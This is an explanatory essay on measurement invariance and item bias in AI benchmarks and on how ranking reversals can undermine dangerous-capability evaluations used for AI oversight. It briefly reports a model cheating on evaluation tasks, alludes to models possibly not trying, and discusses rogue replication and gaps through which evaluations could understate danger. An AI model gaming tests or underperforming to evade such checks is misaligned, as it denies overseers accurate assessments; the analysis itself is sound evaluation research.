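A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same amount of the attribute it measures have the same chance of every score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition, which the psychologist William Meredith published in 1993:

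F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the item scores, ξ for the attribute, g for the group and F for the distribution of scores. Once the attribute is known, the group adds no information about the scores.

Researchers usually test this in steps, starting from a simple model of the score on one item:

X = α + λξ + ε

The loading λ is how much the expected score rises per unit of the attribute, the intercept α is the expected score when the attribute is zero, and ε is noise. For pass-or-fail items, α + λξ is instead the logit of the probability of success. The loading is then the item's discrimination, and the intercept reflects how easy the item is.

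| Level | What all groups share | What happens to the ranking if this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Structure (which items depend on which abilities) | A single ranking compares different things |
| Metric | Structure and loadings | An item favours one group among strong models and the other among weak ones |
| Scalar | Structure, loadings and intercepts | One group has a fixed advantage on an item, which can reverse close pairs from different groups |

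If a coding test measured reasoning in one group of models and recall of memorised solutions in another, its structure would differ between the groups and a joint ranking would have no clear meaning. Unequal loadings are less drastic. Suppose an item has an intercept of 0 in both groups but a loading of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Models with an ability of 2 pass 88.1% of the time in the first group and 73.1% in the second, while models with an ability of −2 pass 11.9% of the time in the first and 26.9% in the second. If only the intercepts differ, say by half a logit, a model in the favoured group does as well on that item as a model in the other group whose ability contributes half a logit more.

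As long as all loadings are positive, unequal loadings and intercepts don't change the ranking within a group, because each item still has a single rising curve for all models in the group. They affect only comparisons between groups.

To test the levels, an analyst first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then with equal loadings, and then with equal loadings and intercepts. The analyst checks how much the fit worsens at each step. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of messages that encourage people to save water and energy, accepts a level if three measures of fit each change by no more than 0.01. Comparing two groups' average attribute requires both equal loadings and equal intercepts.

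### Matching models on ability

Differential item functioning (DIF) is the same problem in a single item. Groups matched on ability differ in their chance of passing the item. In uniform DIF, which corresponds to unequal intercepts, the difference is the same number of logits at every ability level. In non-uniform DIF, which corresponds to unequal loadings, the difference changes with ability and may change sign.

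Matching is necessary because the groups usually differ in ability. Suppose that weak models pass an item 30% of the time and strong ones 70%, whether they are new or old. If 30 of 40 newer models are strong but only 10 of 40 older ones are, 24 newer models and 16 older ones pass. The newer models' odds of passing are 2.25 times those of the older models, although equally able models are equally likely to pass.

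The Mantel-Haenszel method compares groups of models within bands of similar ability and then combines the results. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease.

| Ability band | Newer models: pass, fail | Older models: pass, fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6, 14 | 4, 16 | 1.71 |
| High | 14, 6 | 10, 10 | 2.33 |

Let A and B be the numbers of newer models that pass and fail in a band, C and D the same numbers for older models, and N the total. The pooled odds ratio is

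Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N) = (6×16/40 + 14×10/40) / (14×4/40 + 6×10/40) = 5.9/2.9 = 2.03

A newer model's odds of passing are about twice those of an equally able older model, an advantage of ln 2.03 = 0.71 logits.

This could still be chance. If the item had no DIF, the 34 passes would split evenly within each band on average, and 17 newer models would pass. In fact, 20 did. The standard deviation is about 2.1, so z is only 1.4. Reaching 1.96 would take about twice as many models with the same pass rates.

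A pooled odds ratio can also miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose 10 of 20 newer models pass the item in each band, while 6 of 20 older models pass in the low band and 14 of 20 in the high band. The item favours newer models in the low band and older models in the high band, but the two effects cancel, so the pooled ratio is exactly 1.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed this version in 1990. It predicts the logit of success on an item from ability θ and a group marker g, which is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones:

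logit p = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃θg

If β₃ is zero, β₂ measures uniform DIF. Otherwise, the group difference changes with ability, which is non-uniform DIF. For the 80 models in the table, with θ set to 0 in the low band and 1 in the high band, β₂ is 0.54 and β₃ is 0.31. The standard error of β₃ is about 1, so the data provide no evidence of non-uniform DIF. Without the β₃ term, β₂ is about 0.71, which agrees with the Mantel-Haenszel result. An analyst can also enter each model's estimated ability instead of sorting models into bands.

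### Anchor items and purification

Both methods need a measure of ability, which normally comes from the same test whose items are being checked. If half the items favour newer models by one logit, the total score includes part of that advantage, so newer models look about half a logit more able than they are. After models are matched on this score, the favourable items seem to help newer models by only half a logit, and the neutral items seem to hurt them by half a logit.

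More data would not solve this. The predicted pass rates all stay the same if we add 0.4 to every newer model's ability and subtract 0.4 from the newer models' advantage on every item. The analyst can therefore learn from the answers only that some items favour newer models more than other items do, and needs an outside assumption to determine which items are neutral.

To make that assumption, the analyst chooses anchor items, which are treated as free of DIF and used to estimate ability. If nobody knows which items are neutral, the analyst can search for them by purification. The analyst first estimates ability from all items, then removes those that show DIF, estimates ability again from the rest and repeats the test. This works well if only a few items are biased. But if most items favour newer models by a similar amount, purification may keep those and remove the neutral ones.

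Translating a test can change the difficulty of many of its items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used the answers of just over 100 models to compare item difficulty between language versions of a test, rather than between groups of models. Its anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Of the remaining items, an average of 48.3% in a set of school mathematics problems and 31.8% in a multilingual version of MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from the English originals.

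Choosing anchors by their stable ranks doesn't completely remove the circularity. If all the anchors became one logit harder in Swahili, Swahili would appear harder in general. Dhar and colleagues tested only for changes in difficulty, because discrimination varied so much between languages that they could not find a set of items to anchor it. On the mathematics problems, agreement between languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.185 when items were ranked by discrimination and 0.526 when they were ranked by difficulty.

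### Newer models on hard programming problems

The LiveCodeBench test by Meng and colleagues uses easy and medium problems as anchors to see whether newer models do better on hard problems than their ability predicts. The 1,055 problems come from programming contests and have external difficulty labels. The data cover 66 models, 14 released before September 2024 and 52 after. The models' success rates were 83% on the 322 easy problems, 45% on the 383 medium ones and 18% on the 350 hard ones.

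The researchers estimated each model's ability θ from the easy and medium problems alone. They then kept θ fixed and fitted the results on the hard problems with

logit p = αθ + c + δ·new

where c is how easy the problem is, "new" is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, and α is the discrimination of hard problems relative to the others. The remaining term, δ, is the newer models' extra advantage on hard problems. It is the same at every ability, so this is a test for uniform DIF.

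With α set to 1, δ was 0.45 logits. In simulations, errors in the ability estimates inflated δ slightly, and correcting for this reduced it to 0.40. An extra 0.40 logits would, for example, raise a model's chance of solving a problem from 18% to 25%.

Meng and colleagues set α themselves because the data could not separate it from δ. The newer models were also more capable on the easy and medium problems. If hard problems separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, the newer models would gain more on them, which would look much like a bonus for being new. When the researchers estimated α and δ together, even the sign of δ depended on where the calculation started, so they reported δ for several values of α.

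| Discrimination of hard problems (α) | Extra advantage of newer models (δ) |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.35 |
| 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 |
| about 1.22 | 0 |

Raising α by 0.1 lowers δ by about 0.2 logits, as expected if the newer models were about two logits more able on average. The effect would disappear if hard problems discriminated about a fifth more sharply than the others. Meng and colleagues call α = 1 conservative because they estimate the true value at 0.83. But in one of their simulations, the same type of fit returned 0.83 when the true value was 1, so setting α to 1 may be closer to a best guess than a cautious choice.

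The result also depends on the anchors. Before the correction, δ is 0.72 with only the easy problems as anchors and 0.32 with only the medium ones. Because the advantage is relative, the data would be the same if the newer models were 0.40 logits worse than expected on easy and medium problems instead of 0.40 logits better on hard ones. A Mantel-Haenszel test, which doesn't assume a logistic curve, gave an odds ratio of 1.84 in favour of the newer models, but it could compare the groups only at the lower abilities, where both old and new models were present.

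### Why the interval by model family includes zero

The uncertainty in the gain depends on what one wants to generalise to. To calculate their intervals, Meng and colleagues resampled problems, models or whole model families with replacement and re-estimated δ each time. Resampling problems gives a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.67, and resampling models gives one from 0.09 to 0.60. Before correction, resampling families gives an interval from −0.25 to 0.73, which includes zero.

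There are only 11 families, and OpenAI's is the largest, with 18 of the 66 models. Leaving out OpenAI lowers the uncorrected gain from 0.45 to 0.15, while leaving out any other family keeps it between 0.44 and 0.55. Each estimate behind the family interval uses 11 families drawn with replacement, so about 35% of the estimates, or (10/11)¹¹, exclude OpenAI, the developer that contributes most to the result.

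Part of the drop without OpenAI occurs because the set of developers represented in the data changes after September 2024. Only four families have models from both before and after that date. Within those four, the gain from old to new models is 0.52 logits (interval 0.21 to 0.76). Without OpenAI, the gain is 0.19 logits (interval −0.10 to 0.51). The evidence for a gain among the tested models is fairly good, but we can infer little from it about models from developers outside the data.

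### Which pairs the gain would reverse

A gain of 0.40 logits reverses the ranking of two models only if an older model leads a newer one by less than 0.40 logits on the anchor problems. The table assumes that all problems within a level are alike and that the older model scores 83%, 45% and 18%.

| Older model's lead in ability | Newer model: easy | Newer model: medium | Newer model: hard | Order on hard problems |
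|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 logits | 81.5% | 42.5% | 22.9% | Reversed |
| 0.2 logits | 80.0% | 40.1% | 21.1% | Reversed |
| 0.4 logits | 76.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% | Tied |
| 0.6 logits | 72.8% | 31.0% | 15.2% | Held |

An older model could therefore lead by nearly 10 points on medium problems and still fall behind on hard ones. But the newer models are so much more capable on average that few older models lead them. The gain would not change the order of two newer models, since both would have it. The gain is also an average, and the strongest reasoning models account for much of it, so one of them might overcome a larger deficit.

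Such reversals would be hard to confirm for a single pair of models. In the second row, the newer model leads by 3 points on the hard problems, which is about one unpaired standard error for a set of 350 problems.

### Near ties between model families

Differential item functioning (DIF) between developers' model families can reverse the order of two models with similar scores, even when the mix of easy and hard items stays the same. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied this at ETH Zurich with five benchmarks and the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. For each benchmark, between 1,823 and 5,000 models had answered every item.

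The two researchers divided the models into halves so that no account had published models in both. In one half, they estimated several abilities for each model without using the family labels. They then measured how much easier or harder each item was for each family than those abilities predicted. An item's DIF was the gap between the family it favoured most and the family it favoured least. After three rounds of purification, they kept the 50% of items with the least DIF and used them to score the other half of the models. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

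The shortened test kept half the items from every subject and every difficulty band. Weighting the items restored each band's original share, so the shortened test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty as the full one.

Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order between the full benchmark and the low-DIF half. Changes were far more common among near ties, which are pairs whose full scores differed by at most one percentage point.

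| Benchmark | Near ties | Reversed on the low-DIF half | Reversed on a random half (median) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 points |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 points |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points |

Any short test will reverse some near ties by chance, so Zheng and Yang compared the low-DIF half of each benchmark with 1,000 random halves that had the same number of items from every subject and easiness band. On four benchmarks, none of the random halves reversed as many near ties as the low-DIF half did. On MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF half reversed 47.1% of near ties, so a lead of under one point on the full test hardly predicted which model would lead on that half.

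A second control used random sets whose items also separated models about as well as the low-DIF items did. With this control, the excess on the four benchmarks was 14 to 24 points, so a loss of discrimination can't explain most of it.

Family differences account for only part of the excess. Near ties between same-family models published by different accounts also reversed about 10 points more often than on random halves. The excess was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. Selecting low-DIF items thus seems to change what the test measures for all models, as well as remove items that favour particular families.

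The size of the effect also depends on the statistical method used to estimate ability. With a different method, the excess fell from 24.4 points to 9.2 on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. It remained statistically significant on all four benchmarks, so the existence of the effect is more certain than its size.

WinoGrande, which asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, showed no excess. It has only 1,267 items, so nearly tied models differ by at most 12 answers. Random halves of the items already reversed a third of these pairs, which leaves less room for DIF to add reversals. WinoGrande's items did favour particular model families, and the pattern was similar in both halves of the models, but these advantages may have mostly cancelled out across the test. The null result is somewhat unstable, since excluding the Mistral models produced a significant excess of 6.4 points.

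These reversals occur between a full test and a half of it that has the same mix of difficulty. They show that a hard version could reverse the order of two models with close scores just by containing more items that favour one model family. Because difficulty was matched, they aren't evidence that any model does better on hard items.

### A faulty item or a real skill

Developers train language models to different degrees on different data, which is a general reason to expect DIF between them. Sühr and colleagues argue that measurement invariance between models therefore can't be assumed. Their example is MMLU, which contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training on law could raise a model's total score considerably. They consider it absurd to say that this training would make the model more intelligent in general. They still accept leaderboards as a way to compare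 models on a dataset, but not as measurements of intelligence.

The argument depends on what the test is meant to measure. Law questions work differently for a model with extra training in law if the test is meant to measure general intelligence. But if it is meant to measure knowledge of the subjects in MMLU, the extra training improved exactly what the test measures. The argument also leaves open how many rankings such differences affect. Zheng and Yang's results suggest that they affect few rankings overall but many among near ties.

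The same ambiguity affects every finding of differential item functioning (DIF). An item may favour a model family because its wording or answer format suits those models, or because they are better at a skill the item properly requires. Matching models on one ability can't distinguish these cases, since a model that is unusually good at algebra for its overall level will show an advantage on algebra items. For example, Paquin and Jain report DIF between model families on MMLU, but a difference in mathematical skill could produce some of it.

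Zheng and Yang reduced this problem by matching on 8 to 128 abilities, depending on the benchmark and which half of the models they analyzed. But in five of their ten analyses, the largest number they could try gave the best predictions, which suggests that some differences in skill remained. Such a flexible adjustment may also have removed some family differences unrelated to skill.

Zheng and Yang looked for the cause by comparing 250 high-DIF items with 250 similar items that had less DIF. Two language models labelled the items without being told which set each came from, and none of ten content features was reliably more common in either set. The low-DIF items also didn't raise any model family's scores on every benchmark. On average, they raised Gemma models' scores by 2.0 points on MMLU but lowered them by 0.5 points on HellaSwag. Zheng and Yang therefore don't claim that the low-DIF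 items make a better test or that anyone should delete the others.

The newer models' gain on LiveCodeBench is more likely to reflect a real skill, because solving hard programming problems is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. If so, the hard problems are sound, but the single ability number does not adequately describe the models.

New items can again help to find the cause. For instance, if one model family leads on multiple-choice algebra questions, an evaluator can ask for written answers to new algebra problems. If the family still leads, it is probably better at algebra.

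### Too few models, and too many relatives

DIF methods come from exams that thousands of people take. To detect uniform DIF of 0.40 logits on one item that about half of each group passes, with 80% power, an analyst needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8/0.40² ≈ 390

models in each group. LiveCodeBench had 14 older models. Meng and colleagues could still estimate an effect because they combined 350 hard problems, but the result is an average and doesn't show which problems favour newer models. Testing items one by one also calls for a correction for the number of tests.

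Models that share a base or training data add less information than unrelated ones. If the 390 models in a group came from ten families of 39, and relatives' results on the item had a correlation of just 0.1, the group would provide about as much information as 81 unrelated models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 MMLU models include only 869 distinct ones, which fall into 50 combinations of base family and size.

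Running the same models more often doesn't enlarge the sample of models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave a 240-item questionnaire to 25 models 15 times each and found five underlying traits. Averaging the runs left this structure almost unchanged. But after leaving out OpenAI's four models, the similarity of one trait, verbosity, to its original version was 0.61, where 0.95 counts as equivalent. Testing whether two groups of models have the same structure is even harder, because it means dividing such a small sample.

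Samples for safety benchmarks are also small by the standards of human testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, and 134 of them had a valid score for every item used. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that classical methods of fitting item response models sometimes could not handle very large benchmarks, and that faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

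When a reversal involves only two models, each group contains a single model, so an analyst can't tell whether an item works differently for a whole family or one model is unusual. Testing several other models from each developer on the same items would help. If most of them show the same pattern, DIF between the families becomes a plausible explanation, though the pattern may instead reflect a skill that models in one family share.

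## What reversals do to tests of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators test AI models for dangerous capabilities with stand-in tasks, which need some of the same skills as a real attack but harm nobody, because they can't ask a model to attack a real hospital's network. From the results, they infer what the model could do outside the test. They may infer that a model is safe because it fails an easier task or scores no higher than an acceptable predecessor, or that a test has become useless because a model passes it. Each inference depends on an assumption about order that a reversal can make false.

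### Failing an easier task

The argument from inability compares a stand-in task, E, with a dangerous task, D.

1. The model fails E.
2. Any model that can do D can also do E.
3. So the model cannot do D.

The second premise requires E to be easier than D for every AI model, not just for people. If a model can do D but fails E, evaluators will think it safer than it is. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR mentions agents that solved many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An evaluator who had used party planning as an easier test in place of programming would have judged those agents harmless.

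Evaluators often set a maximum score on E instead of requiring complete failure. A reversal between two models can then cause the same error even if both score higher on E than on D. Suppose the hard items in the opening example are dangerous tasks, and evaluators can tolerate model A's 30% success rate on them. They set A's 95% score on the easy items as the limit for later models. Model B scores 90% on the easy items, which is under the limit, but succeeds on 40% of the dangerous tasks.

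A model may also fail E for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. One range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, which controls industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections and could not complete it, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking operational technology. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

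Limits on resources can cause failures too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrower cyber tests when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, but it solved that task every time without the limit. The agent software also affects results. METR estimated Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 2 h 42 min with METR's own software but at under an hour with OpenAI's Codex software, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

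A few failed attempts rule out little. If a model succeeds with probability p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

METR had Codex-Max attempt two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. It failed all five attempts at each project, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. Three of those five attempts used an earlier checkpoint, so the final version failed only two attempts on each, which is compatible with a rate of up to 78%.

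The argument is safest when E is a necessary step in D. An attacker who can't move from one computer to the next won't take over a network, however good they are at everything else. Where no such step exists, evaluators need results from many models showing that none fails E but succeeds at something close to D. They also need enough attempts, generous token limits, good agent software and some reason to think the model was trying.

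### Scoring no higher than an earlier model

The argument from comparison relies on the order of models instead of the order of tasks.

1. The new model scores no higher on the tests than an earlier one.
2. The model with the higher test score is also better at the dangerous tasks.
3. The earlier model's risk was acceptable, and people will use the new model under similar conditions.
4. So the new model's risk is acceptable.

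A reversal makes the second premise false. If the new model scores lower on the tests but does better on the dangerous tasks, evaluators will approve a model that they should have restricted. In the opposite case, they may restrict the model needlessly.

METR used a looser version of this argument in November 2025, when it called Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement. It considered two dangers, AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to operate independently of people. METR had already judged that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either. It had defined "incremental" as a gain no larger than that from o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful change in architecture or in what the model could access that would affect the risk.

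Codex-Max's 50% horizon was about 18% longer than GPT-5's 2 h 17 min, while GPT-5's was about 49% longer than o3's. Codex-Max's 80% horizon was also slightly longer than GPT-5's, at about half an hour compared with 26 minutes. Because Codex-Max ranked above GPT-5 at both success rates, METR's results show no reversal between the two models.

METR still had to relate its results on software tasks to the two dangers. It treated the horizons as rough upper limits on real-world ability, because earlier agents had done better on software benchmarks than in messier settings. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons* page also reports that performance drops substantially when METR scores the agents' work as a whole instead of with an automatic check. But this evidence comes from past models, and a new model that was unusually good at messy work could score below GPT-5 on software tasks and still be more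 dangerous.

European rules allow a similar comparison. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers who sign up need not publish a summary of their risk report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, adds that such a model can be exempt from independent external evaluation, and that the decision rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. But on a test where two thirds of the items are easy, models A and B from the opening example both score 73.3%, so anyone who compared only the totals would call them similar, even though B passes a third more of the hard items.

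The talk *The EU Code of Practice* describes how a developer that trains three sizes of model at once might demonstrate the safety of the largest, then rely on that for the smaller ones if they have similar safeguards. This works only if the largest model is at least as good as the smaller ones at every dangerous skill. A smaller model can score higher on a test, as Claude Sonnet 4 did against the larger Opus 4 on ARC-AGI-1. Chance could easily explain that difference, but it shows why a developer should check the smaller models too.

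To support the argument, evaluators should compare the models separately on each relevant skill and difficulty level, and show that the new model isn't ahead by more than a stated margin. Failing to find a significant lead is not enough, because if two models each succeed in 5 of 10 attempts, the new one could still be ahead by 37 percentage points (one-sided 95% limit). Ruling out a 10-point lead with 80% power takes about 310 unpaired items per model if both have a true pass rate of 50%.

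### What the Mythos Preview review found

Comparing models skill by skill clarified the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each skill.

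To measure how well models exploit known flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). In Anthropic's own tests on real software, Mythos Preview could often develop exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models rarely managed.

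The sceptics had missed the gap for two reasons. Some of the published results came from an early checkpoint, which really was close to GPT-5.5, rather than from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they could not separate the two models. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, newer tests that were further from saturation, did separate them.

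The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no unsaturated benchmark isolates that skill. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very capable at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been very good too. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

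Epoch AI did not find Mythos Preview behind GPT-5.5 at either skill, so this was not a reversal. Still, someone could have underestimated how well Mythos Preview exploits flaws from its results on curl, or might have overestimated its lead in finding them from the cyber index. A fairer comparison would give older and newer models the same code and budget, then count real flaws and false alarms.

The EU code partly addresses the confusion over checkpoints. When developers compare models, it defines a "model" as a single version, so a comparison with the early checkpoint would not have covered the checkpoint Anthropic released.

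### Did models keep their order on harder cyber tests?

Official and developer tests from 2026 allow a few comparisons between easier and harder cyber tasks. In AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The last row of the table uses figures that Epoch AI collected from Anthropic. The easier test in that row measures how often a model could make a program crash, while the harder one, CyScenarioBench, requires it to complete a whole attack.

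| Models | Easier test | Harder test | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint), GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones: 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | Cooling Tower: 3 of 10, 0 of 10 | Held |
| Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint), Mythos Preview (earlier checkpoint) | The Last Ones: 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | Cooling Tower: 3 of 10, none | Held |
| Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 | Causing a crash: 80%, 76.7%, 61.5% | CyScenarioBench: 36.7%, 29.2%, 16.6% | Held |

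No ranking reverses between the two ranges, but ten attempts are too few to establish a ranking. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 37% of the time on The Last Ones and 21% on Cooling Tower. Calling Cooling Tower the harder range is also somewhat circular, because the main evidence is that models took longer to solve it.

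AISI also sorts its shorter hacking challenges into four difficulty levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Mythos Preview passed 73% of the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens on the two lower levels and up to 50 million on the two upper ones. If two models swapped ranks between the lower and upper levels, the larger token budget could be the reason.

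### Passing a saturated test

A third argument concerns the test itself.

1. A test can rule out a dangerous capability only for models that fail it.
2. The current model passes nearly every item.
3. Any later model that is more capable will do so too.
4. So the test can no longer rule anything out for this model or later ones.

The first two premises settle the matter for the current model. The third, about order, is false if a later model does better on hard tasks but worse on easy ones. Evaluators who have retired the test will then miss this weakness and may overestimate the model's danger, especially if causing harm requires many simple steps in a row. Rerunning the old test on each new model usually costs little and would show whether the third premise still holds. The test also remains useful for weaker models, such as small ones that anyone can download.

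Passing a saturated test doesn't show that a model has the dangerous capability either. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. But on the range The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in only 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in only 3 of 10. Even that range is easier than a real attack on a well-defended company, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

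AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tests because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. But AISI notes that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets. The limit therefore shrinks their lead over older models and could even reverse it, which would make the newest models look less dangerous than they are.

METR's software tasks reached a similar point in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the tasks were nearly saturated and that it had become very hard to tell capability levels apart. She gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks behind METR's original estimates had mostly taken people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

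In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

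Strong coding results therefore don't carry over to every part of research. The judgement tasks suggest that models still can't do part of an AI researcher's job, but an evaluator who used only the saturated coding tests might conclude that models could replace AI researchers. Harder coding tasks alone would not correct this mistake.

### Thresholds at 50% and 80% success

Rules that use a fixed limit must also specify a success rate, and the choice can determine which model they flag. In METR's late-2025 figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longer 50% horizon (4 h 49 min against 2 h 42 min), while Codex-Max had the longer 80% horizon (32 minutes against 27). The difference at 80% is very uncertain. Based on these figures, a limit of 4 hours at 50% success would flag only Opus 4.5, and a limit of 30 minutes at 80% would flag only Codex-Max.

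A limit of a few minutes at 80% success would have another drawback. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore move a model far past such a limit, and two models of almost equal ability could fall on opposite sides of it.

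The right success rate depends on how the harm would come about. METR's fitted curves predict that Opus 4.5 completes 43% of 8-hour tasks and Codex-Max 28%. If an attacker could try such a task three times, and the attempts were independent, Opus would be the more dangerous model, with an 81% chance of at least one success compared with 63% for Codex-Max. Codex-Max would be more dangerous in an operation with twenty 5-minute steps that all had to work the first time. The curves predict success on 91% of 5-minute tasks for Opus and 95% for Codex-Max, so the whole operation would succeed 15% of the time with Opus and 36% with Codex-Max.

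Occasional success matters most when failures use few resources and go unnoticed, and when the attacker can recognise a success. Someone developing an exploit on their own computer can try hundreds of times and keep the version that works. Reliability matters more when attacking a defended network, because one failed attempt may alert the defenders. It also matters more for rogue replication, which METR expects to require dependable performance over long and complex operations.

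Allowing more attempts can by itself reverse a ranking. Suppose model L has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while model M always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. M leads 40% to 30% with one attempt per task, but L leads 94% to 40% with eight. Most cyber benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection count success on a single attempt, but Anthropic's test on smart contracts allows 8 attempts and OpenAI's cyber ranges allow 16. Two models could therefore swap places between these tests even if the tests required the same skills. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting success after one attempt and after many on the same tasks.

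### Many tests, expert judgement and safety margins

An evaluator could reply that nobody approves a model because of one score. METR left a wide margin when it judged Codex-Max, and it also drew on other benchmarks, a review of the model's written reasoning, several checks of its own method, and OpenAI's statements about training and access, which METR did not verify.

METR set that margin by estimating many plausible growth rates for the horizons of OpenAI's models and projecting the horizon forward at each rate. It shifted the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using a similar model internally before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave a 50% horizon of 13 h 25 min by April 2026. METR then used a more cautious limit of 20 hours in its argument, which it still considered too low for either danger.

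A small reversal doesn't change the conclusion when the margin is this large. Codex-Max's horizon would have had to be more than seven times as long to reach the 20-hour limit, so it hardly mattered whether the model was slightly ahead of GPT-5 or slightly behind. The margin was also large enough to allow for some scoring errors. METR had counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting successful cheating as success and removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to about 5 h 15 min, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, still under the limit.

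But the margin was too small to cover some errors that affect every model. ErnestScribbler calculated that if human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as they usually vary between people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The projected 13 h 25 min could then really be about 31 hours, which is over the fixed limit of 20 hours, although the comparison with GPT-5 would still hold.

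Progress also soon removed much of the margin. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 came from a different developer, so this estimate doesn't directly test METR's projection for OpenAI. But the estimate's uncertainty interval extended well past 20 hours, so METR could no longer use those tasks to show that a leading model was below the limit.

Using many tests helps only if at least one of them requires the skill that makes the model dangerous and evaluators look at each result separately. If they average the scores, or combine them into an index with one number per model, low scores on the other tests can hide a high score on the relevant one. Evaluators could instead investigate whenever any one test raises an alarm, but this would produce more false alarms. Five independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will produce at least one false alarm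 23% of the time.

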